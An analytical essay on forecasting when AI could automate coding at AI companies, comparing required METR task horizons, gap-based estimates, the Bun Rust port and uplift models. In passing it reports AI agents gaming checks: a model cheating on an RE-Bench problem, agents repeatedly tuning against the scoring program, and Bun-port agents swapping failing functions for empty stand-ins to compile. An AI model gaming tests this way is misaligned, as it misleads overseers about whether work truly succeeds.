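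Ngo makes a similar argument about projects that take much longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem. He writes that people can almost always break them into subtasks that don't require understanding the whole project, although that understanding often helps. He used this argument to explain why a one-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything. Applying it to a one-month system depends on year-long projects also splitting into month-long ones, which he did not claim.

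At an AI company, the assumption is fairly reasonable for much of the work, because researchers would still choose the experiments and each experiment is a natural unit of coding. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that difficult coding projects take about a month at the low end and that very difficult ones take about six months. If they are right, planning only has to extend an AI's ability from one-month tasks to six-month tasks. They also think humans find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks, but they are unsure whether this is true of AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

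A system that could do every month-long part of a year-long task, and also plan how the parts fit together, would complete the year-long task, so its measured horizon would be longer than a month. A horizon of only a month therefore suggests that the system can't do the planning or that the longer tasks don't split. This problem for the argument could be resolved by METR's rule about what counts as one task, under which a year-long project that splits cleanly is a batch of shorter tasks. A system with a one-month horizon might finish such a project. The disagreement is then about how much of a laboratory's coding doesn't split cleanly.

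Some work clearly doesn't divide into short tasks that can be done separately. Suppose one engineer writes a program that loads training data and another writes one that saves the state of the model every few minutes. Each program works when tested alone, but when both run on thousands of chips, they compete for the same network and training slows sharply. Finding the cause requires someone who understands both programs, and neither of the original tasks included that job. Other subtasks are short only for someone who already knows the system well. An engineer who has worked on it for months might find a fault in an hour, while a newcomer would first need weeks to learn how its parts fit together.

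Early design mistakes are harder still to deal with. In the first week of a project, a system might choose a file format that doesn't record where each piece of training data came from. Every later component uses the format and passes its tests. In the eighth month, the researchers need to remove one source of data and find that seven months of work rests on a format that makes this impossible. A month-long test would never reveal the mistake because it would end long before the mistake did any harm.

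How much this matters depends on how soon a company can detect a failure. Suppose a year-long project has 12 month-long parts, and a system succeeds at each part half the time. If the company can recognise a failed part immediately and run it again, the project takes about 24 attempts. If failures stay hidden until the end, all 12 parts have to be right the first time, which has a one in 4,096 chance of happening. Even a system that got each part right 95% of the time would then complete the project only 54% of the time.

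Hidden mistakes waste less time when the coder is fast. A company with a slow automated coder might lose months to a bad design. At 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer, a superhuman coder could redo seven months of that engineer's work in about 39 hours. It could build a whole system on a bad design and then start again with little delay, provided that it could tell the design was at fault and didn't have to repeat long experiments.

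If the system can't find its own mistakes, people have to find them. According to METR's January note, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a system that needs help less often will probably fail in more complex ways. If it needs help half as often but each problem takes an engineer twice as long to fix, the company needs as many engineering hours as before.

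## The view that the horizon must reach years or centuries

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote the April 2025 forecast with Jurkovic, but he thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic did. His median was ten years. By December 2025 it had risen to more than a century, even though he was by then forecasting the automated coder, an easier milestone. Lifland started from the length of real projects at an AI company and converted it to the scale of METR's tests, so these figures aren't literal project lengths. The conversion is the main reason they are so long.

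### Six months of real work

Lifland first estimated the horizon a system would need on an AI company's real coding tasks, measuring each task's length by how long the best people would take with strong incentives to finish. Lifland and Jurkovic give his median as six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He thought a system that could do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon of less than a week was highly unlikely to be enough.

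Lifland wanted to put even more weight on very long horizons than a lognormal distribution allows. He thought this limitation mattered less because he expected horizons to be growing very fast by the time they reached years.

Six months is only about four times Jurkovic's median. If Lifland had stopped there, the two would hardly have disagreed.

### Converting to METR's scale

The trend that forecasters extrapolate comes from METR's suite, and nobody has a trend of AI performance on real six-month projects. Lifland therefore had to estimate what horizon a system would show on a hypothetical extension of the suite by the time it was good enough for those projects. Assuming that METR would keep timing people as it does now, he estimated ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

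| Horizon required for a superhuman coder (Lifland, April 2025) | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real laboratory tasks, timed on the best engineers | 1 week | 6 months | 12 years |
| Extrapolation of METR's suite, with METR's way of timing people | 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years |
| Second row divided by the first | about 4 | 20 | 100 |

Both rows assume 80% success. Lifland kept the success rate fixed and put the whole adjustment into the length.

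Lifland had two main reasons for raising the figure. The first is that real work has difficulties that a longer version of METR's suite would leave out. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, which makes them fair to humans and AI alike. He guessed that the most important omission was poor feedback. A program scores METR's tasks, whereas an engineer who changes how a model trains may wait weeks to find out whether the change helped, and may be unable to separate its effect from those of other changes made in the same month.

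His other reason is that METR times slower people than the ones he had in mind, who were the best engineers working in code they already knew. On problems in METR's own code, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Timing slower people makes horizons look longer. If a job takes the best engineer one month and METR's contractor four, an AI that can do it gets credit for a four-month task.

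Lifland also had a reason to lower the figure, since METR's tasks might in some ways be harder than real ones. Some of the scoring programs are unrealistically strict. If a working program produces output in the wrong format, a colleague would send it back for a five-minute fix, but a scoring program may count it as a failure.

He did not say how much each reason contributed, but a made-up breakdown shows how they could combine into a factor of 20. Suppose the system has to handle jobs that take the best engineer 1,000 hours, or about six months. METR measures task length by the time its contractors take, and they are four times as slow, so it would count the same jobs as 4,000 hours. Suppose also that vague goals and late feedback make a real job as hard for the AI as a METR task five times as long. The system then needs a horizon of 20,000 hours on METR's suite, or ten work years.

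Unfamiliarity with the code probably contributes little on jobs this long, as Lifland noted. Three weeks spent learning the code would add only about 12% to a six-month job. Most of the factor of 20 must therefore come from the skill of the people and the difficulties that METR's tasks leave out. Those difficulties are the more plausible source of a large factor, because skill alone could explain it only if the best engineers were many times as fast as experienced professionals on jobs lasting months.

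The conversion also explains most of the gap between Lifland and Jurkovic. Their medians differ by a factor of about 80, which is a factor of 20 from the conversion multiplied by a factor of four from the length of real work. Jurkovic gave a single estimate and did not separately adjust for the differences between METR's tests and coding at an AI lab. Someone who thinks those differences are small can accept nearly all of Lifland's reasoning about real projects and still reach an estimate close to Jurkovic's.

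### What a horizon of 1,200 years would mean

The longest tasks in METR's original suite take people about 30 hours. Ten work years is nearly 700 times as long, and 1,200 years is 80,000 times as long. Nobody has written a task of either length, and METR couldn't time a person doing one. A forecaster who requires a horizon of 1,200 years is predicting where a system would be on METR's scale, if the scale extended that far, once the system could handle projects that take engineers months or years.

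A horizon of 1,200 years on METR's scale could correspond to very different amounts of real work, because nobody is sure how to convert between the two. It equals six months of real work if each of those months is worth 2,400 months on METR's scale, or 12 years if each month is worth 100. Lifland conceded that 1,200 years sounds high, but he thought it plausible that the gaps between METR's tasks and the real world were very big, or that METR's contractors were far slower than the engineers a superhuman coder has to match.

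If his uncertainty about the exchange rate was independent of his uncertainty about real projects, his two intervals imply an 80% interval for the rate of about 0.6 to 700. At 0.6, METR's tasks would be harder than real ones of the same length, so the required horizon on METR's suite would be shorter than the real projects.

The reasoning is coherent, but it relies on a scale that has no agreed meaning beyond existing tasks. In its January note on the limits of task horizons, METR (2026) calls it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of horizons of months or years. One reason is that METR never precisely defined the larger population of tasks its suite is meant to represent, so reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends.

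One researcher might extend METR's task suite with ever longer self-contained problems, each with a clear goal and a scoring program. A system could do very well on those and still be unable to manage a messy six-month project, so the required horizon might be a century. Another researcher might add projects with vague goals, large existing codebases and colleagues who change their minds. That suite would resemble a laboratory's own work, so a horizon of six months to a year might be enough. Lifland's ten-year horizon applies to the first kind of extension. If METR changes its mix of tasks, as it has begun to do by adding more open-ended ones, forecasters have to estimate the required horizon again.

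### From ten years to more than a century

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses the required horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder takes. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms. The model extrapolates METR's trend against effective compute and finds the amount at which the trend reaches the required horizon. According to the AI Futures Project, the horizon keeps growing after that but no longer directly affects the results.

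In this model, Lifland's median estimate of the horizon required for an automated coder was about 125 to 130 years at 80% success. The group wrote in December that it was looking only at 80% horizons, and in April 2026 it called the same setting the "80% time horizon requirement". Nobody can check whether 50% horizons would still be five times as long as 80% horizons at such lengths, but if they were, Lifland's requirement would be more than 600 years at 50% success, the measure that METR's headline figures use.

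The increase is surprising because the milestone had become easier. The requirements for speed and low cost can't explain it, since the April 2025 forecast already dealt with those separately. If Lifland still thought six months of real work was about right, his exchange rate had risen from 20 to at least 250.

The figure makes more sense as a value on an artificial scale than as the literal length of a task. It could be literal if one counts the labour of a whole team, since a laboratory with 500 engineers does 125 years of work in three months, and building a large training system might easily take that much. But most of that work is divided among the engineers, so it would not count as one task under METR's rule.

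The best argument for such a high horizon is that AI ability is uneven. An automated coder has to be good enough at everything the coding staff does, including the tasks AI is worst at. Lifland made a related point in August 2026 on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that by the time an AI can fully replace a human coder, it will probably be much better than humans at most tasks. AI does best on neat, checkable tasks like METR's, so a system that had only just become adequate at the messiest laboratory work could have an enormous horizon on METR's suite.

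The record so far gives this some support. When Lifland and Jurkovic published their forecast, Lifland wrote that progress on easily checked benchmark tasks had consistently surprised him and others, while the real-world effect had been smaller than he would have expected. Differences this large also do occur, since METR's horizons for software are 40 to 100 times longer than its horizons for operating a computer by sight. If six months of real work required a benchmark horizon longer by the same factor, that horizon would be 20 to 50 years. This example probably overstates the case, though, because AI's difficulty with visual tasks comes partly from poor vision, and a laboratory's coding is much closer to METR's software tasks than clicking through a screen is. A rate of 250 between two kinds of coding is possible, but this evidence is not enough to support it.

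Lifland also thinks that once the horizon is this long, adding years takes little extra ability. In the AXRP interview, he described an intuition that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, although both are fivefold increases. A system has to learn many different things to get from one minute to five. A system that can do a 100-year task already knows how to plan and how to notice and correct its mistakes, and a small improvement in those abilities helps with many steps of every long task. Lifland admitted that he has had trouble stating this in a formally sound way.

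If he is right, a system may need only slightly more ability to reach a horizon of 125 years than to reach one of ten years, and the increase in his median is less dramatic than it looks. But a horizon in years would then be a poor guide to ability, because a small error in judging a system's ability would produce a huge error in the horizon.

### Kokotajlo's three years, then one

Daniel Kokotajlo, who uses the same model with his own settings, started with a median required horizon of three years at 80% success, about a fortieth of Lifland's. In the December post he said he was quite nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, partly because he didn't know whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or the horizon would have to reach 100 years.

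Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates may differ partly because the two men understand a horizon differently. Kokotajlo wrote that a horizon of length X naturally means that a company is better off hiring a human for coding tasks much longer than X and using the AI for tasks much shorter than X. Under that definition, a horizon already refers to useful work, so no conversion is needed. A system with a three-year horizon would beat human coders on everything except projects of many years, which few laboratories have. Kokotajlo's three years is then better compared with Lifland's six months of real work, and it is well inside Lifland's interval of one week to 12 years. However, the model applies Kokotajlo's figure to METR's measured trend, which works only if METR's hours are a fairly good guide to useful work, and Lifland doubts that they are.

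In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his horizon requirement from three years to one. The only reason the AI Futures Project gave was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The group reported no such change for Lifland, who had seen the same model.

An impressive model can change a forecast in two ways. It can show that horizons are growing faster than expected, which brings the date closer without changing the required horizon. The group had already accounted for this by adding Opus 4.6 to its data and shortening its estimate of the doubling time. The model can also justify a lower required horizon, but only if it is more useful than its own horizon suggested. If a system that METR rates at 12 hours does work expected only from a system rated at 36, the required horizon should fall to a third of what it was.

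Something like this may have impressed Kokotajlo. The update says that, besides the growth in METR's measurements, an even bigger shift may have occurred in the real world, where coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". It notes that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. That is respectable evidence that the agents were useful. But nearly all of that money presumably came from companies that still had programmers, so it is better evidence of uplift than of AI's ability to replace a coding staff.

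An impression is also weak evidence for choosing between one year and three. If the usual fivefold gap holds, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of two or three hours, and a work year is about 800 times as long. A model with a horizon of a few hours could look equally impressive today whether the right figure is one year or three. People are also bad at judging AI's usefulness from experience. The group's own December post cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was speeding them up. Kokotajlo's impression deserves more weight than most because he has followed AI progress closely for years and reports that his intuitions have worked pretty well. But it is still one person's reaction to one model, and he gives no measure of what the model did or what would have counted as unimpressive.

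Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace of one doubling every four months. His median date for an automated coder moved by about a year and a half, so most of the change came from other factors.

### How much so wide an estimate can tell anyone

Lifland's April 2025 interval, from one month to 1,200 years, spans a factor of 14,400, more than the whole range of task lengths in METR's suite. An interval this wide seems to rule out almost nothing, and readers can easily mistake its median for a finding. Estimates from other people familiar with METR's measurements don't narrow it much. Kokotajlo's estimate is one year, Lifland's is 125 years, and Thomas Kwa of METR derived a figure of about 14 years from guesses about uplift.

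Filan, who worked at METR at the time but not on task horizons, pressed Lifland on this in the AXRP interview. He asked whether someone with different intuitions who fit the past data equally well, but got a date of 2045 instead of 2027, would have an equally legitimate forecast. He added that it could matter a lot whether a superhuman coder needed a task horizon of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hours, which is also hard to work out.

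Lifland largely agreed. He called the dependence on intuition "just an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting" and said people "disagree wildly" about how capable an automated coder needs to be. He thinks fixing this would take a trend that people can agree, at least roughly, how to extrapolate, and some agreement about what its different levels mean. In his view, METR's trend comes closer to this than anything before it but could still be improved a lot.

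This answer justifies the width of the interval better than it justifies the median. Someone who doesn't know the exchange rate should give a wide interval, because a narrower one would hide that uncertainty. But the answer gives an outsider little reason to prefer 125 years to 14.

Lifland's other defence is that the exact requirement may not matter much. He expects superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes more easily than the last, and if that growth is steep enough, a system's horizon goes from ten years to 1,200 very quickly. But this defence depends on another uncertain judgement, about how steep the growth will be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the setting for how quickly doublings get easier could by itself move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and suggests that task horizon may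 be too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that setting well. In the interview, Lifland named the shape of the growth and the required horizon as the approach's two biggest limitations. Problems with the two also tend to occur together, because if very long tasks turn out to need new skills after all, a requirement of 125 years is much harder to reach and the growth that was supposed to reach it quickly doesn't happen.

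Lifland's interval is still informative because it implies a probability for each horizon, which can be compared with the one Jurkovic's interval implies. The figures below exclude speed and cost and are based on the assumption that both men meant 80% success on METR's scale.

| Horizon on METR's scale | Jurkovic: chance that it is enough | Lifland, April 2025: chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
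| One work week | 20% | 5% |
| One work month | 42% | 10% |
| One work year | 83% | 27% |
| Ten work years | 98% | 50% |
| 100 work years | over 99% | 73% |

Lifland is unsure what horizon would be enough but fairly confident that a month would not be. If a company replaced its whole coding staff with a system that had a one-month horizon, the result would favour Jurkovic's distribution over Lifland's by about four to one. If the system could not replace the staff, the result would favour Lifland's by only about 1.5 to one, because Jurkovic also thought a month would more likely than not be too short. If a system with a one-year horizon still could not replace them, that would favour Lifland's by more than four to one. To get that evidence, METR or someone else would need tasks long enough to show that a system had reached a one-year horizon.

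## The view that task length is only one of several gaps

Lifland's ten-year requirement uses one number to account for every difference between METR's tests and a laboratory's coding. Lifland and Jurkovic also used a method called "benchmarks and gaps", which treats those differences separately. They started from a system that has mastered a benchmark of AI research engineering, listed what the system still couldn't do, and estimated how many months of progress each item would take. Task length is one item on the list. Lifland gave this method significantly more weight than extrapolating horizons because he thought it useful to model the gaps explicitly instead of raising the required horizon to allow for them.

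### Starting from RE-Bench

The benchmark is RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour problems that also forms a small part of METR's suite. Its problems resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies. One is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to train GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions. A program scores each solution on a continuous scale, and anyone attempting the problem can run that program at any time to check their score.

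Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They left out one that models could solve by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. That model held the record at the time. Its best score over several attempts was about 0.6, close to the median for people after eight hours. They counted the benchmark as mastered once a model averaged 1.5 without costing more than a person. That score beats about 95% of human attempts, and they thought the best human would average roughly the same. An S-curve fitted to past records reached 1.5 in 2026.

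Even a system that good at RE-Bench would have shown its skill only on small programs, because a typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code in files that total about 500. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the system to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, and they put its 80% horizon at about 2.5 hours. By Naam's reading of the chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, so AI has already passed this starting point, judged by horizon alone.

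### Milestones that build on one another

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote a milestone for each gap. A system reaches the horizon milestone when it can develop a wide variety of the software projects that AI research involves, under these conditions:

- The projects take people about a month (160 hours), and the system succeeds at 80% of them.
- A project changes up to 10,000 lines of code, in files that total up to 20,000 lines.
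- The system gets clear instructions, unit tests (small programs that check parts of the code) and other reliable feedback.
- It works at least as fast and as cheaply as a person.

The milestone's line counts and its one-month task length are both rough. In METR's suite, the amount of code grows approximately in proportion to task length. A work month is 20 times as long as eight hours, so scaling up the RE-Bench figures would give 5,000 lines changed in files totalling 10,000, half of what the milestone specifies. For the task length, Lifland and Jurkovic used a range of eight to 1,000 hours in their simulation, with a median of about 89 hours, or a little over two work weeks.

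Each later milestone keeps the previous one's conditions and makes one of them harder. For the codebase milestone, the system must change more than 20,000 lines in files that total more than 500,000 lines. For the feedback milestone, it must do the same without tests, working from a vague description of what the project should deliver. It must then handle several interdependent projects, such as a training pipeline and the pipeline that analyses its results, and after that the exact projects that AI companies pursue. The last named requirement is to match the speed and low cost of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic also added an allowance for unforeseen difficulties.

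Under these definitions, a system that reaches one milestone has reached all the earlier ones, so the forecasters can add up the gaps without counting the same progress twice. If a system learns most of what it needs for large codebases while learning to do month-long projects, the codebase gap covers only what it still has to learn.

The horizon rises above a month as the other gaps close. An engineer who needs a month to add a feature to a tidy program might need three months if the request is vague and the codebase has half a million lines and no tests. A system that can do the harder version is doing three-month tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore held every other condition fixed once a system had met it but let the horizon keep rising, and they guessed that it would reach about six months by the end. Lifland uses the same figure for real laboratory tasks in his other method.

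### How large the gaps are

Two professional forecasters at the forecasting company FutureSearch made their own estimates with the same method. The table gives each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate, as a median with an 80% interval. The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up its own development.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
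| Large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Work without supplied feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialisation | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Unknown gaps | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
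| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected the horizon gap to close faster than either of the others did, yet its total is the largest by far. The horizon accounts for about half of Jurkovic's total, 42% of Lifland's and only 17% of FutureSearch's. If a system reached the horizon milestone tomorrow, it would still be about 17 months of progress from a superhuman coder by Jurkovic's medians, two years by Lifland's and five years by FutureSearch's. The true medians would be somewhat higher, because each estimate has a long upper tail. For FutureSearch, then, a one-month horizon on clean tasks is weak evidence of whether a company can do without its engineers.

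The forecast also depends on the gap sizes chosen. Using this method, Jurkovic's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027, Lifland's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032, although they roughly agreed on when AI would master RE-Bench.

### Half a million lines of code

Lifland estimated three months for large codebases by treating code size as another kind of horizon. The milestone doubles the number of lines changed and multiplies the size of the files by 25. He thought the lines changed mattered more, so he counted the two together as a fourfold increase, or two doublings. Since code size grows in step with task length in METR's suite, two doublings should take about six months. He halved that because nothing else about the tasks gets harder. Jurkovic gave the same reasons.

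Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explains in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* why its forecasters allowed 11 months. They thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of work from the small changes the trend is based on. Systems might need a new training method that uses artificial examples of good large changes, which could be slow to produce. FutureSearch also said that a system might have to understand a million lines to make the right change, and that finding a bug in a large program may be harder than writing new code of the same length.

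Their caution was reasonable given the evidence available in April 2025. The extrapolation goes from files of about 500 lines to files of 500,000 lines, a factor of 1,000, and is based on data analysis that Lifland and Jurkovic themselves called very rough.

### Work that nobody scores

FutureSearch disagreed most with the other two about feedback. AI systems learn from human raters, from models that imitate human raters, or from automatic checks such as unit tests. Schwarz argued that if a task takes people six months, and they need as long to produce examples or check results, it is hard to see how anyone could develop an AI to do it in much less than six months. His argument works best for projects unlike any a company has finished before, because a company has records of its past projects. It can also train systems on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to long ones.

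The FutureSearch forecasters added that a system would need to remember and weigh the shifting aims of dozens of colleagues, which no test suite captures. They also noted that agents relied heavily on RE-Bench's scoring program, running it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. A substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting settings until the score improved. The forecasters thought systems would probably no longer rely on the scoring program this way by the time they reached the feedback milestone.

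Lifland first estimated that working without several scored attempts would require one to 18 months of progress. Handling truly vague tasks would require two to ten times as much. But a system that could already manage huge coding projects would have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, so 10% to 50% would remain. Multiplying the midpoints of the three ranges, taken on a logarithmic scale as his method requires, gives about four months. Lifland had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of six.

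Jurkovic's figure fits his own reasoning less well. He guessed that repeated scored attempts were worth four to eight months on RE-Bench and made up a third of the feedback gap, so the whole gap was 12 to 24 months. Half of it would already be closed, leaving six to 12 months. He then widened the range to 0.5 to 18 months to express his uncertainty. This divided the low end by 12 but multiplied the high end by only 1.5, which pulled the median down to three months. His reasons support eight or nine months, about half of FutureSearch's figure instead of a sixth.

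### Whether long tasks already contain the rest

Lifland argues, against views like FutureSearch's, that a system can't learn to do month-long projects without learning most of the other skills on the way. Even when a project comes with tests for the finished program, nobody supplies a test for each decision inside it, so a bad early choice may go unnoticed for weeks. To finish such projects four times out of five, a system must be able to judge unfinished work, recover from its mistakes and keep track of parts that affect one another.

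FutureSearch accepted this argument for some gaps. Its forecasters allowed only two months for interacting projects and 2.4 months for specialisation, reasoning that a system that had reached the earlier milestones would have most of the necessary skill. Schwarz rejected the argument for feedback because he doubted that longer horizons would close that gap nearly as much.

Lifland himself acknowledged the weak point, which is that AI systems might keep improving at checkable tasks through trial and error, with little gain in the general reasoning that vague tasks need. A system could then reach a one-month horizon having learned much less about judging its own work than a person would from the same projects. Whether this happens depends on how AI systems achieve longer horizons, which the definition of the milestone doesn't specify.

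### The port of Bun

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many common memory errors. He mainly used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with about 64 copies running at once at the peak. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The finished version passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

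Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) provided some outside confirmation that the port is real and in use. He searched the installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. The estimate of three engineers for a year comes only from Sumner.

The port supports Lifland and Jurkovic's short estimate for codebase size. A model with an 80% horizon of perhaps a few hours worked across more code than the codebase milestone requires, long before anyone had shown that AI could do month-long projects at 80% reliability. But the port only partly tests FutureSearch's worry, because the agents could translate most of the 1,448 files one at a time and keep the existing design. They seldom had to understand the whole program to decide on a change. By METR's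 rule, much of the job was a batch of shorter tasks. Some of the work did involve many parts of the program at once, because the new version could not have circular dependencies between its parts. Removing them exposed about 16,000 compiler errors.

The port is weak evidence of how well agents work without feedback, because few projects have had so much. The old program defined what the new one should do, the compiler checked every part, and the tests contained more than a million checks. Even so, when the goal was to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Another 19 faults got past the tests and turned up later. In one, a placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

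Schwarz's leading candidate for an unknown gap was communication among agents about who does which part and how the parts go back together. Sumner ran into a crude form of this problem about two minutes into the full translation, when agents began running version-control commands that hid or erased one another's unsaved work. Banning those commands solved it, but a person noticed the problem and chose the fix. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the process, so the port is an example of enormous uplift rather than an automated coder.

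### Designing a program without its source

The benchmark described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* requires an AI to design a program's structure itself, which the Bun agents did not have to do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark with METR. The AI must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and use a set of sample tests. Its version must give exactly the same output as the original on those tests and on others it has never seen.

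The conditions are close to those of the horizon milestone. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. The best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests. But one such success does not show 80% reliability across a wide variety of projects. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs. Progress has been fast. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

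The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI reports that AI rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. This suggests that memorisation was not the main cause of success, though it may still have helped. A more basic limit is that AI can use the original program to find out anything about what the new one should do. MirrorCode therefore measures whether AI can handle long tasks and large programs when feedback is plentiful, and its results can't show how wide the feedback gap is.

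### What happens when checking is hard

The best evidence on that gap comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which compares horizons on different kinds of software work. For tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, it estimates a 50% horizon in March 2026 of between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. For tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. A system's horizon would then be 40 to 60 times as long on the first kind of task as on the second.

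These ratios allow a rough check of the table. A factor of 40 to 60 is between five and six doublings, which take 19 to 27 months if the horizon doubles every 3.5 to 4.5 months. The gaps other than horizon, cost and speed add up to 10.6 months for Jurkovic, 17.6 for Lifland and 48.4 for FutureSearch. The estimate based on the ratios is therefore somewhat longer than Lifland's total, much longer than Jurkovic's and only about half of FutureSearch's. The ratios are one researcher's estimates, and the result could be too low, because tasks picked at random include many easy ones and a superhuman coder must also do the hardest.

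Redwood Research also offers a reason for the difference. An agent that can easily write and run its own tests can keep correcting its work for days, so its bad decisions rarely ruin the result. Performance seems to drop most on tasks where the agent loses this ability, even if the company can still score the finished work in training. The further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems smaller. Schwarz was mainly concerned with the shortage of feedback for training. If Redwood Research is right, a shortage of feedback during the work itself lowers performance more, and better training data would close only part of the gap.

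Feedback may not explain the whole difference either. In the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one reader argued that the longest successes came mostly from tasks that are easy to split up and delegate. The reader expected much weaker results on work that would be hard to hand to a giant team with little knowledge of the project. The Bun port fits both explanations, since it was easy to check and easy to divide. A project that was easy to check but hard to divide would help distinguish the two explanations.

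The table has no separate line for poor judgement, which Redwood Research reports was the biggest obstacle in its attempts to automate small research projects. The agents made questionable choices and considered bad work good. On two software projects that were easy to check, they did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, but on an AI research task where the existing solution was already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Part of that shortfall came from choosing which ideas to try, which a superhuman coder can leave to researchers. The rest came from decisions that are part of an engineer's job, such as when code is good enough or how much effort a problem deserves. Redwood Research thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. If so, the remaining gaps would not shrink in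 step with the task horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic's small figures for those gaps depend on the assumption that they mostly will.

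## The view that measured speed-up is a better mark than a horizon

The methods described so far start from tests and then adjust for what the tests leave out. Thomas Kwa of METR prefers to start from uplift at AI companies, meaning how much AI speeds up their work. Uplift already reflects the large codebases, vague requests and late feedback of real projects, so a forecaster who knew it wouldn't have to estimate the effect of each separately. It may also be easier to estimate how much uplift full coding automation would bring than what task horizon it would require.

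Kwa set out his approach in a February 2026 note for METR. He had summarised the AI Futures Project's model and found it very complex, with 33 parameters, and he thought its dates depended far too much on task horizon. His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use horizons.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The model follows the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, written f. People do the rest. If AI takes over half of the tasks, the company can put twice as many people on each remaining task, and the work as a whole goes twice as fast. In general,

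uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

so 50% automation means an uplift of 2, 90% means 10 and 99% means 100. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so quickly that it never holds people up. He also assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others.

Three equations connect automation to the pace of research:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × ln(C × S / E)))

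L is human labour, C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the company's software, so C × S is effective compute. The first equation gives research output, R. The exponent α is small because ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as much progress. If α is 0.3, an uplift of 2 increases research output by only 23%. The second equation describes how research improves software, and a higher β means software gets harder to improve as it gets better. In the third equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Better software raises f, which frees people for the remaining tasks and speeds up research again.

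Kwa describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses".

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour's share of the returns to research, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
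| Difficulty of improving software, β | 0.3 to 1 |
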